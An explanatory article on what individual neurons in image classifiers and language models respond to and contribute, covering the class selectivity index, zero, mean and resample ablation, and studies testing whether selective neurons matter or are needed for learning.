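# What Individual Neurons Reveal About How Deep Networks Learn and What They Represent

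## What does it mean for a neuron to have a function, and how is it measured?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts called neurons or units. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number. A network that names the object in a photograph may contain thousands of neurons, and a large language model (a network that continues text) may contain millions. Engineers don't decide what any neuron is for. Training adjusts the whole network until it does its task well, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each neuron contributes.

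Researchers study single neurons partly to understand how training produces a working network, and partly in the hope of explaining a trained network piece by piece. If a person could describe each neuron's function in a sentence, explaining a network would be long but routine work. Many researchers gave up on that hope for language models. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that these researchers had given up too early. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how one defines and measures a neuron's function.

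The approach comes from neuroscience. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and described each cell by the shapes that made it fire. Measuring one cell's responses to a set of stimuli became the standard first step in studying a nervous system (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020, *Selectivity Considered Harmful*). Researchers on artificial networks adopted the method and much of the vocabulary.

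### Layers, weights and training

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as pixel values, and each layer passes its outputs to the next until the last layer produces the answer. For an image classifier, the answer is a score for each class, such as "cat" or "ship". The layers in between are called hidden layers, and their neurons are the ones that need explaining.

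A neuron computes

a = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The dot product w · x multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The bias b is a constant. f is the activation function, or nonlinearity, and the result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

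Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small numerical example. Three inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 reach a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum on the same inputs is about −3.02, so ReLU sets its activation to zero. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

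Weights start out random. Training then runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the answers are bad. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats with the next batch. For example, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained small image classifiers on 60,000 pictures in batches of 64, going through the set a hundred times, or about 94,000 steps. Ordinary training of this kind adjusts weights to lower the loss of the whole network, and the loss contains no term that rewards a neuron for being understandable.

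A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one point in training. A researcher can use a series of checkpoints to follow the same neuron from its random initial weights to its final state.

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines a network's initial weights and usually the order of the training examples, so two seeds give two separately trained networks even when the design and data are the same. Neuron 17 in one network has no special relation to neuron 17 in the other. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the layer computes. Anyone comparing networks across seeds therefore has to match neurons by their behaviour.

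### What counts as a neuron

In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images during most of the 2010s, a neuron has a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture. The neuron applies the formula above to the patch at each position, producing a map of activations called a feature map or channel. Some researchers use "neuron" for a single position in that map, as Feucht and Bau point out, but most work on single units treats the whole channel as the neuron. This makes sense for studying function because all positions share the same weights. To get one number per image, researchers often average the activations over the map.

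Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention first moves information from one token to another, and then the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons, processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

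The neurons are the hidden elements of the MLP block. The block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies the nonlinearity to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. One can write the outcome as a sum over neurons, leaving out biases:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each aᵢ is a neuron's activation, and each vᵢ is a vector of weights that stays the same for every token after training. So a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls a neuron's incoming weights a key and its output vector a value. The paper's example is a neuron that fires on text describing a period of time and ending in "a", and whose output vector favours "while" as the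 next word. The model studied had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 65,536 in all, and used vectors of 1,024 numbers.

Many current models use a more complicated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried MLP blocks in which two weighted sums multiply each other, and the version known as SwiGLU caught on. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it. A gated neuron of this type has two incoming weight vectors and computes

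a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish is a smoothed ReLU. It stays close to z when z is large, approaches zero when z is very negative, and dips slightly below zero in between. If the gate sum is 3, Swish gives about 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 if the other sum is 2, and −5.7 if it is −2, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. If the gate sum is −6, the activation is about 0.03 in size for either value of the other sum, so the neuron is effectively off.

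An ordinary ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive. A gated neuron's activation can also be negative, which reverses the direction of its output, so a description that covers only positive activations may miss half of what the neuron does. A gated block also has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per block by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count and computation the same.

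### Tuning and effect

People use "function" for two different properties of a neuron. Its tuning is the set of inputs that make it fire. Its effect is what its output changes, in later layers or in the network's final answer. Tuning depends on everything upstream of the neuron and effect on everything downstream. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, sort research on language-model neurons along much the same line. The most common method is to run a model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which a neuron fires hardest, which gives evidence about tuning. Others examine the output vector, for instance by checking which next tokens it makes more likely, and that bears on effect. (Language models can now write such descriptions of neurons automatically, though somebody still has to check them.)

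A neuron's effect on the network cannot be reliably inferred from its tuning. A neuron that fires for every picture of a dog and for nothing else does not help the network recognise dogs if all its outgoing weights are zero. Zero weights are an extreme case, but later layers may also cancel a neuron's contribution.

It is just as easy to construct a neuron that has an effect but no tuning. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every input has no tuning, because no picture drives it more than any other. But the later layers were trained with that 5 always present, so removing it would shift every score that depends on it. A less artificial case is a neuron that tracks how bright an image is, which the next layer uses to correct its other inputs. If all classes of picture are equally bright on average, the neuron looks untuned to anyone who sorts its responses by class, even though it is clearly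 tuned to brightness.

A neuron that responds to a direction in the residual stream can either strengthen or weaken that direction. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compare a neuron's incoming weights with its output vector. Suppose two neurons both fire when the residual stream contains a direction that stands for the prediction "review". One neuron's output vector points along that direction and strengthens the prediction, which they call enrichment. The other's points the opposite way and weakens the prediction, which they call depletion. Both neurons would fire on the same texts, so a reader couldn't tell from those texts which neuron did which.

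### Measuring tuning with the class selectivity index

For image classifiers there is a standard number for how strongly a neuron prefers one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from indices in systems neuroscience. One runs the test images through the network and computes the neuron's mean activation for each class. Let m_max be the mean for the preferred class, the one with the highest value, and m_rest the mean over all other classes. Then

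selectivity = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

A neuron with class means of 0.9 for cats, 0.1 for dogs and 0.2 for ships has m_rest = 0.15. Its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.15) / (0.9 + 0.15), or about 0.71. A neuron whose average response is the same for every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

The index ignores the overall size of the activations, so means of 0.009, 0.001 and 0.002 also give 0.71. A low value does not show that a neuron is uninformative, because, as Morcos and colleagues note, a unit with a little information about every class would score low. A high value can also mislead when there are many classes. With a thousand classes, a neuron that responds with a mean of 1 to both teapots and lorries and 0 to everything else has an m_rest of 1/999 and an index of 0.998, although it does not distinguish teapots from lorries.

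The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. ReLU guarantees this, but gated neurons can have negative activations, so class means of 0.5 and −0.4 would give a "selectivity" of 9. Language models also have no short list of classes to average over. The index is therefore mainly a tool for image networks, and results that use it do not carry over directly to language models.

### Measuring effect by ablation

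Measuring a neuron's effect requires intervening in the network. In an ablation, the researcher removes a neuron's contribution, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures how much worse the answers get. The researcher does this by replacing the neuron's activation, commonly with 0 (zero ablation) or with its average over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation). For a neuron in an MLP block, zero ablation deletes the term aᵢvᵢ from the sum, while mean ablation replaces it with a constant multiple of vᵢ.

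Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different answers. For the neuron whose activation is always 5, zero ablation may wreck the network, but mean ablation changes nothing because the mean is also 5. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues for the mean on the grounds that it would be the best general guess if the later layers had no access to the neuron's actual value. Mean ablation therefore measures what the network loses when the neuron stops varying, while zero ablation also includes the loss of whatever the neuron supplies constantly.

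The mean, however, may be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is 0 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 0.1. Some researchers therefore use resample ablation, which substitutes the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that harms the model's performance least. I would not call any of these the neuron's true effect, because each measures something slightly different. A reported effect therefore means little unless the choice of replacement is reported with it.

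The measured effect of ablating a neuron also depends on whether accuracy is calculated overall or for each class. Suppose a network sorts photographs of birds into 100 species, and it correctly classifies 40 of the 50 test photographs of each species. Its overall accuracy is 80%, or 4,000 out of 5,000. Suppose that ablating one neuron then reduces the number of correct answers for herons from 40 to 10 and leaves the other species unchanged. Accuracy on herons falls from 80% to 20%, but overall accuracy falls only to 79.4%, or 3,970 out of 5,000, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the neuron hardly matters.

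Overall accuracy can understate the loss even more, because a network that stops answering "heron" also stops mislabeling other images as herons. If it now correctly labels 20 photographs of egrets and storks that it used to call herons, the total correct rises to 3,990, and overall accuracy is down by only 0.2 points.

For this reason, Meyes and colleagues measure the damage class by class. They also compute a second selectivity index by replacing each class's mean activation in the formula with its change in accuracy. If ablation lowers accuracy on herons by 60 points and leaves the other classes unchanged, this index is 1. Each neuron then has one score for how selectively it fires and another for how selectively its removal lowers accuracy, and the two can differ.

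Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablating a neuron may have little effect even if the property it carries is essential, because other neurons may carry the same property. Ablation also tests a finished network, whose other weights formed with the neuron in place, so it cannot show whether a network trained differently would have needed such a neuron.

### Why single neurons might be the right place to look

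Tuning and ablation can also be applied to combinations of neurons. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in an n-dimensional activation space, where each neuron is one axis. A weighted sum, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another, defines another direction in this space. Its value also varies with the input, so we can test what drives it and what happens when it is removed. There are infinitely many such directions, which raises the question of whether there is any reason besides convenience to single out neurons.

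The main argument is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither value is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So what a layer computes depends on the axes ReLU acts along, which are the individual neurons.

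The next layer's weights can make up for a rotation, or any other matrix A applied before the activation function f, only if there is a matrix B such that f(Az) = B f(z) for every z. The weights can then absorb the inverse of B, and the network computes the same function as before. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that for ReLU, the only matrices A with such a B are those that reorder the neurons, multiply each by a positive number, or do both. A random rotation is not one of these, so the next layer can't make up for it.

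The residual stream is the standard contrast. Blocks take input from it and add to it through matrices, and apart from a normalisation step, no nonlinearity acts on its separate coordinates. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to match would therefore give the same model with entirely different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They also report that some coordinates stand out in trained models anyway, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately.

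When the architecture singles out certain axes in this way, researchers say it has a privileged basis. Gated neurons have one too, since the multiplication and the Swish function both act on each neuron separately. However, multiplying both w_in and the output vector by −1 reverses the sign of a gated neuron's activation without changing what the model does. The sign of the activation on a text is therefore a convention, and it has meaning only in combination with the neuron's output vector.

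This argument shows that neurons differ from arbitrary directions, so training may align meaningful properties of the input with them, but it does not show that training does so. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, not as a guarantee that it is. The next layer receives weighted sums of all the neurons, so a network can spread one property over many of them. One neuron can also respond to several unrelated things (a polysemantic neuron), perhaps because the layer represents more properties than it has neurons (superposition).

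## What happens when single neurons are deleted from a trained network?

Much of the research on deleting neurons responds to an experiment that Morcos and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2018. They found that networks that do better on new images depend less on individual neurons, and that neurons that respond mainly to one class matter no more than others. Other researchers soon challenged the second finding, and the disagreement depended largely on how each group measured the damage from deleting neurons.

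### Networks that memorise are easier to damage

A network generalises if it works on examples it did not see in training. A large network can instead memorise the answer for every training image, which does not help it with new ones. To induce memorisation, Morcos and colleagues shuffled a fraction of the training labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Because shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures, a network can only get them right by memorising them.

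They did this with three kinds of network. The smallest had two hidden layers and read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). An 11-layer convolutional network sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one sorted photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet. They removed more and more neurons from each trained network in random order, setting their activations to zero, and tracked the accuracy. In the convolutional networks they removed whole channels, and only from the last three layers.

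A cumulative ablation curve plots accuracy against the fraction of neurons removed. Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on random labels has nothing to generalise, so the curves start near 100% and fall to chance. In all three cases, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than the networks trained on true labels, though a network with more shuffled labels did not always fail sooner than one with fewer.

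Morcos and colleagues suggest that true labels follow regularities, and one regularity covers many images, while shuffled labels have to be stored separately. Separate storage would take up more of the network's capacity, so deleting a random neuron would be more likely to destroy something the network needs. They offer this as a rough intuition and did not test it directly. They did test whether the effect was specific to neurons by adding random noise to all the activations at once, which disturbs the layer along directions that match no single neuron. Performance again fell more in the networks trained on shuffled labels.

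Shuffled labels are artificial, so the group also trained 200 networks of one design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the random starting point, the order of the data and the size of the training steps. The five networks that generalised best withstood the deletion of neurons better than the five that generalised worst.

### Detecting overfitting without a test set

A network starts to overfit when further training improves its results on the training examples but worsens them on new ones. Engineers normally detect this by holding back some labelled examples as a test. Cumulative ablation needs only the training examples, so Morcos and colleagues asked whether it could also detect overfitting. They summarised each curve by the area under it. If accuracy stayed at 100% until half the neurons were deleted and then dropped to zero, the area would be 0.5. If it stayed there until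 80% were deleted, the area would be 0.8.

As they trained a network to classify digits, the area began to shrink at the same point where the training loss and test loss began to diverge. Area and test loss had a Spearman correlation of −0.728 during training. (This measure compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.) They then trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with 96 different combinations of training settings, and found a correlation of 0.914 between area and test accuracy. When they used area to choose a combination from random subsets of 48, they chose the one with the highest test accuracy 13% of the time and one of the top five 83% of the time. On average, the chosen combination's test accuracy was about one percentage point below the best in the subset.

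This result is promising for cases where labelled data are scarce, but it comes from small datasets, and a network can resist deletion for reasons other than good generalisation. The most obvious is dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the neurons at every training step, so the network has to learn to do without them. Digit-recognition networks trained with 10, 20 or 30% dropout lost almost no accuracy until about that fraction of neurons was deleted, whether their labels were true or shuffled. Past that point, the networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can protect memorised answers by copying them to just enough other neurons to survive the dropout. Detecting memorisation by ablation therefore requires deleting a larger fraction of neurons than dropout did.

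CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input using that input's average and spread over the current batch of examples, were consistently more robust to deletion. Their channels were also much less class-selective but had higher mutual information with the class. This means that a channel's activation carried more information about the image's class overall, but singled out one class less sharply.

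Later researchers have used the area to measure generalisation, but it does not simply track accuracy. *AL2* (2020) reports larger areas for networks trained with an extra penalty on their activations, even at a stage of training when they performed about as well as networks without the penalty. The area may be an early indicator of overfitting, or it may sometimes reflect differences that don't matter in practice.

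### Selective neurons and overall performance

To test whether selective neurons matter more, Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time and compared the increase in test loss with each unit's class selectivity index. In the digit network the correlation was 0.095, and deleting many of the highly selective units barely affected the loss. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity was unrelated to the increase in loss. On ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than the others. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

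Morcos and Barrett (2018) report in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that "cat neurons" are easier to interpret than neurons that respond to a confusing mixture of images, but no more important. The full paper suggests that highly selective units may even harm a network. The evidence for this was indirect. Batch normalisation improves networks and also lowers selectivity, but the lower selectivity may not be what improves them. Leavitt and Morcos later tested the idea by training networks for or against selectivity. Morcos and colleagues also point out that they measured selectivity only for classes. A neuron that responds to wheels, which appear in several classes, may have an unremarkable selectivity index and still be easy to interpret.

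### One neuron can matter greatly to a few classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar deletions but measured accuracy on each class separately. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

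For more than half of the units in that layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activation space at random, deleted one of the new axes, and rotated back. Picking the worst class inflates both sets of results equally, but deleting a neuron still did more damage to its worst class than deleting a random direction did. Trained neurons therefore tend to line up with information about particular classes, as might be expected from the argument about the nonlinearity.

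The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it depends on how one measures damage. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that deleting more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but found that it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The two strongest predictors of damage to the worst-hit class were class selectivity and how closely a unit's activation followed the network's predicted probability for a class. A unit's overlap with a labelled visual concept, such as "bed", was a weaker predictor.

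They also tested whether a unit's tuning predicts which class is hurt most by deleting it. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two copies trained from other seeds. Given only a unit's selectivity for each class, it correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. Tuning is therefore evidence about a unit's effect, though predictions based on it were still wrong for most units.

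The total size of a unit's incoming weights predicted both overall damage and damage to the worst-hit class. This relationship doesn't extend to single weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* that the largest 10% of weights overlapped by at most about 25% with those whose removal reduced accuracy the most.

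Much of the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues comes from averaging over classes, as in the earlier heron example. If deleting a less selective unit lowers accuracy by half a point in every class, it does more damage overall than deleting the bed unit did, but the unit would never stand out in a list of worst-hit classes.

With ten classes, however, averaging hides much less. If deleting a unit lowers accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class by 20 points, it lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, which should be visible. Averaging over classes therefore can't be the whole reason why Morcos and colleagues found hardly any positive relation on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10.

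### Layers, groups and redundancy

Part of the remaining difference comes from pooling neurons from different layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained small fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and removed neurons in order of selectivity. Across a whole network, selectivity predicted the damage poorly. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, though, removing the selective neurons did more damage than removing the others.

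A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 3 and 4 points, respectively. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 1 point. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four, the more selective neurons seem to matter less. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The networks that Morcos and colleagues studied had the conditions for it, since selectivity rose with depth and deletions did more damage in early layers.

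But Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately, and still found no relation in the later ones. The two teams studied different kinds of network and removed different numbers of neurons at a time. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons in groups because large networks are redundant, so deleting one neuron reveals little if others carry the same information. An earlier paper by Meyes's group, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), likewise found that some features have several units representing them. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference.

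Deleting a single neuron from a language model can have little effect or a large one. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons involved in using "an" before a vowel. It measures damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one deleted, and 4.56 with all six deleted. In another group, which copies earlier text, deleting one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

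Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, deleted groups of units more systematically. In four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, they measured how much more strongly each unit responded to a chosen class than to other classes, and how active it was on average. They used these two measures to sort each layer's units into a four-by-four grid with the same number of units in every cell, then deleted one cell at a time. They measured damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

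In all four networks, deleting the units that were both most selective and most active did the most damage. For pictures of bookcases, removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed the right answer down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. The damage varied widely between classes, and for the junco, a small bird, it did not exceed 60 places in any layer. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other groups mattered. The pattern was weaker in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, and in MobileNetV2 highly active units were important more generally.

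The result makes sense because the usual selectivity index ignores the overall size of the activations. It gives a high score to a unit that barely fires, and setting such a unit's activation to zero changes little. Zeroing a very active unit is a bigger disturbance, so the role of activity is partly built into the method. But activity alone does not explain the pattern in AlexNet and VGG16, where deleting very active units with low selectivity did little damage.

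Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the class from each neuron's activations alone. It worked well for the neurons most selective for the class and for neurons that responded to everything except the class. Although the second group contained information about the class, the network could still recognise the class after those neurons were deleted.

Meyes and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in another way, in three small networks that classified digits, Japanese characters and clothing. They placed every neuron on a two-dimensional map, with neurons that responded similarly to the test images close together. They then coloured the map three times, first by activity in response to one picture, then by class selectivity, and then by how selectively deleting each neuron affected a class. Clusters appeared each time, but in different places. In the clothing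 network, for example, the neurons most selective for trousers were not necessarily the most active when the network was shown trousers. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure describes a neuron's role. They judged this mostly by eye, and Hayne and colleagues object that maps combining all layers can hide patterns within a single layer.

Classes also differ in how much of a network they depend on. When Meyes and colleagues deleted half the channels in the first layer of the character network, accuracy on one character fell by 30.9 points, while accuracy on another dropped by 0.4. Some single deletions in the clothing network raised accuracy on a class, probably because the network stopped confusing that class with another.

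### Results from newer networks

All the selectivity results above come from small networks or from image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2018. Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine transformers and other kinds of data, and mostly find that a neuron's responses alone don't reliably show how important it is.

In the closest modern test, *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of satellite radar images. These images contain a grainy noise called speckle, which makes the model's reconstructions worse. The model has 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle. When Singh and Krishna gave these neurons the activations they would have had on a clean image, which is roughly the opposite of an ablation, the reconstructions got slightly worse. They also used a gradient-based estimate of each neuron's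 effect on the result to choose 64 other neurons in the first MLP block, and checked the choice on new scenes. The same intervention on these 64 recovered 44.1% of the lost quality, compared with 0.2 to 5.1% for three random sets of 64.

A neuron's selectivity for a class can still help predict how much deleting it will affect that class. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that deleting neurons specific to a class of sound affected classification of that class more than deleting random neurons did, although accuracy rose for some musical genres. Choosing neurons by their effect on the output seems to work better than choosing them by their response to the input. In an image transformer, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that deleting groups of channels chosen by their contributions to the output did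 damage more specific to the intended class than deleting groups chosen by their activations.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a language model. Each test deleted 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total. Performance fell by 17.8% when the deleted neurons had a much larger estimated impact on examples of the target task than on random text. It barely changed when they had a high average impact across all inputs or were chosen at random.

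Large language models also tolerate a lot of random deletion. According to *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), deleting 15% of a model's neurons at random usually left its performance nearly unchanged, while deleting under 2%, chosen because they worked together, seriously harmed it. In the most extreme case, reported in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), removing three particular neurons out of more than 1.1 billion made a large model useless at every task tested. Those neurons may, for example, have supplied large and fairly constant values that later layers need in order to work at all, so the result doesn't show that they contained all of the model's abilities.

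### Damage that misleads

Deleting a neuron gives the later layers a combination of inputs that they may never have received in training. Some of the damage may come from those layers malfunctioning on unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of what the neuron contributed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push activations outside their natural range, which can activate pathways dormant in normal use. Sometimes the shift is harmless because later layers ignore it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell which has happened because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions worked for the right reason.

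Replacing a neuron's activation with its average should reduce this problem, but it doesn't always. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, it did more damage than replacing the activation with zero, so they used zero throughout. Amjad and colleagues found that it did less damage than zero in a few of their networks. One plausible reason the average can do more damage is that a ReLU neuron often outputs zero, so the next layer often receives that value, while the neuron may hardly ever output its average.

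Ablation can also understate a neuron's contribution. In language models, deleting one component often causes later components to partly restore the original answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this compensation, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several models, though it was incomplete and varied a lot.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for why a network seems to compensate for a deleted neuron than backup parts switching on. Suppose neuron A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron B always subtracts half of whatever A adds, leaving a net contribution of 1.5. If A is deleted, B has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 3. B appears to have made up for half the loss, but it is following the same rule as before.

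To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and the wrong answer. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons step by step, and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup component would have stayed idle until the signal had mostly gone. Even in the undamaged model, 52 of those 68 worked against the main neurons. The evidence covers one narrow task and components chosen because their output vectors favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so other cases of self-repair may work differently. Where this explanation holds, the damage from ablating a neuron measures its contribution minus the opposition that disappears with it.

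## Does a network need class-selective neurons in order to learn?

To find out whether a network needs class-selective neurons in order to learn, researchers have to interfere with selectivity during training, because ablating neurons in a finished network can't answer that question.

Leavitt and Morcos found in 2020 that image classifiers need much less selectivity than they normally develop. In an article for Meta AI that year, they asked whether selectivity helps a network learn or is only a by-product, like a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't move it. Three years later, a team that included both of them found that selectivity may help at the very start of training, even if it matters little afterwards.

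### Adding selectivity to the loss

The selectivity index changes smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can raise or lower it while also improving the network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added it to the loss:

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − αS

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier. The sum runs over the classes c, ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. S is the mean selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers so that the later layers, which have more units, don't dominate. S leaves out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective because each one is the score for a class.

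The sign of the coefficient α determines whether training lowers or raises selectivity, and the size of α determines how strongly. Suppose the cross-entropy is 2.00 and S is 0.35. With α = −1, the total loss is 2.35, and reducing S to 0.22 lowers it as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13. With α = −10, the same reduction lowers the total loss as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than 1.3. A positive α favors higher selectivity, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

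Leavitt and Morcos trained three kinds of convolutional network, with 20 seeds for each value of α. Two were ResNets, which have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, much like the residual stream in a transformer. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity at α = 0 | Accuracy when selectivity is lowered | Accuracy when selectivity is raised |
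|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 2 points higher at a selectivity of 0.22, unchanged at 0.12, increasingly worse below 0.10 | Lower already at α = 0.1, about 25% at α = 5 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | Unchanged after a 2.5-fold reduction, about 2 points lower after a 20-fold reduction | About 5 points lower at α = 0.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5 points lower after a 5-fold reduction, about 1 point lower after a 10-fold reduction | Lower already at α = 0.1 |

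Lowering selectivity raised ResNet18's test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% at the best setting. It didn't improve the two CIFAR-10 networks, but removing most of their selectivity reduced their accuracy only slightly. Even small increases in selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. At the same strength, ResNet18 networks with lowered selectivity (α = −2) were 6 points more accurate than those with raised selectivity (α = 2).

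Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations for the damage from raising selectivity. The first was that the extra term had created dead ReLU units, which output zero for every training image, so they get no gradient and can't recover. The ResNet20 networks with raised selectivity did contain more dead units, but accuracy still fell when a version of ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs eliminated them. The second was that units had achieved high scores by rarely firing, which the index allows. But at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped, most units still responded to at least 80% of the images.

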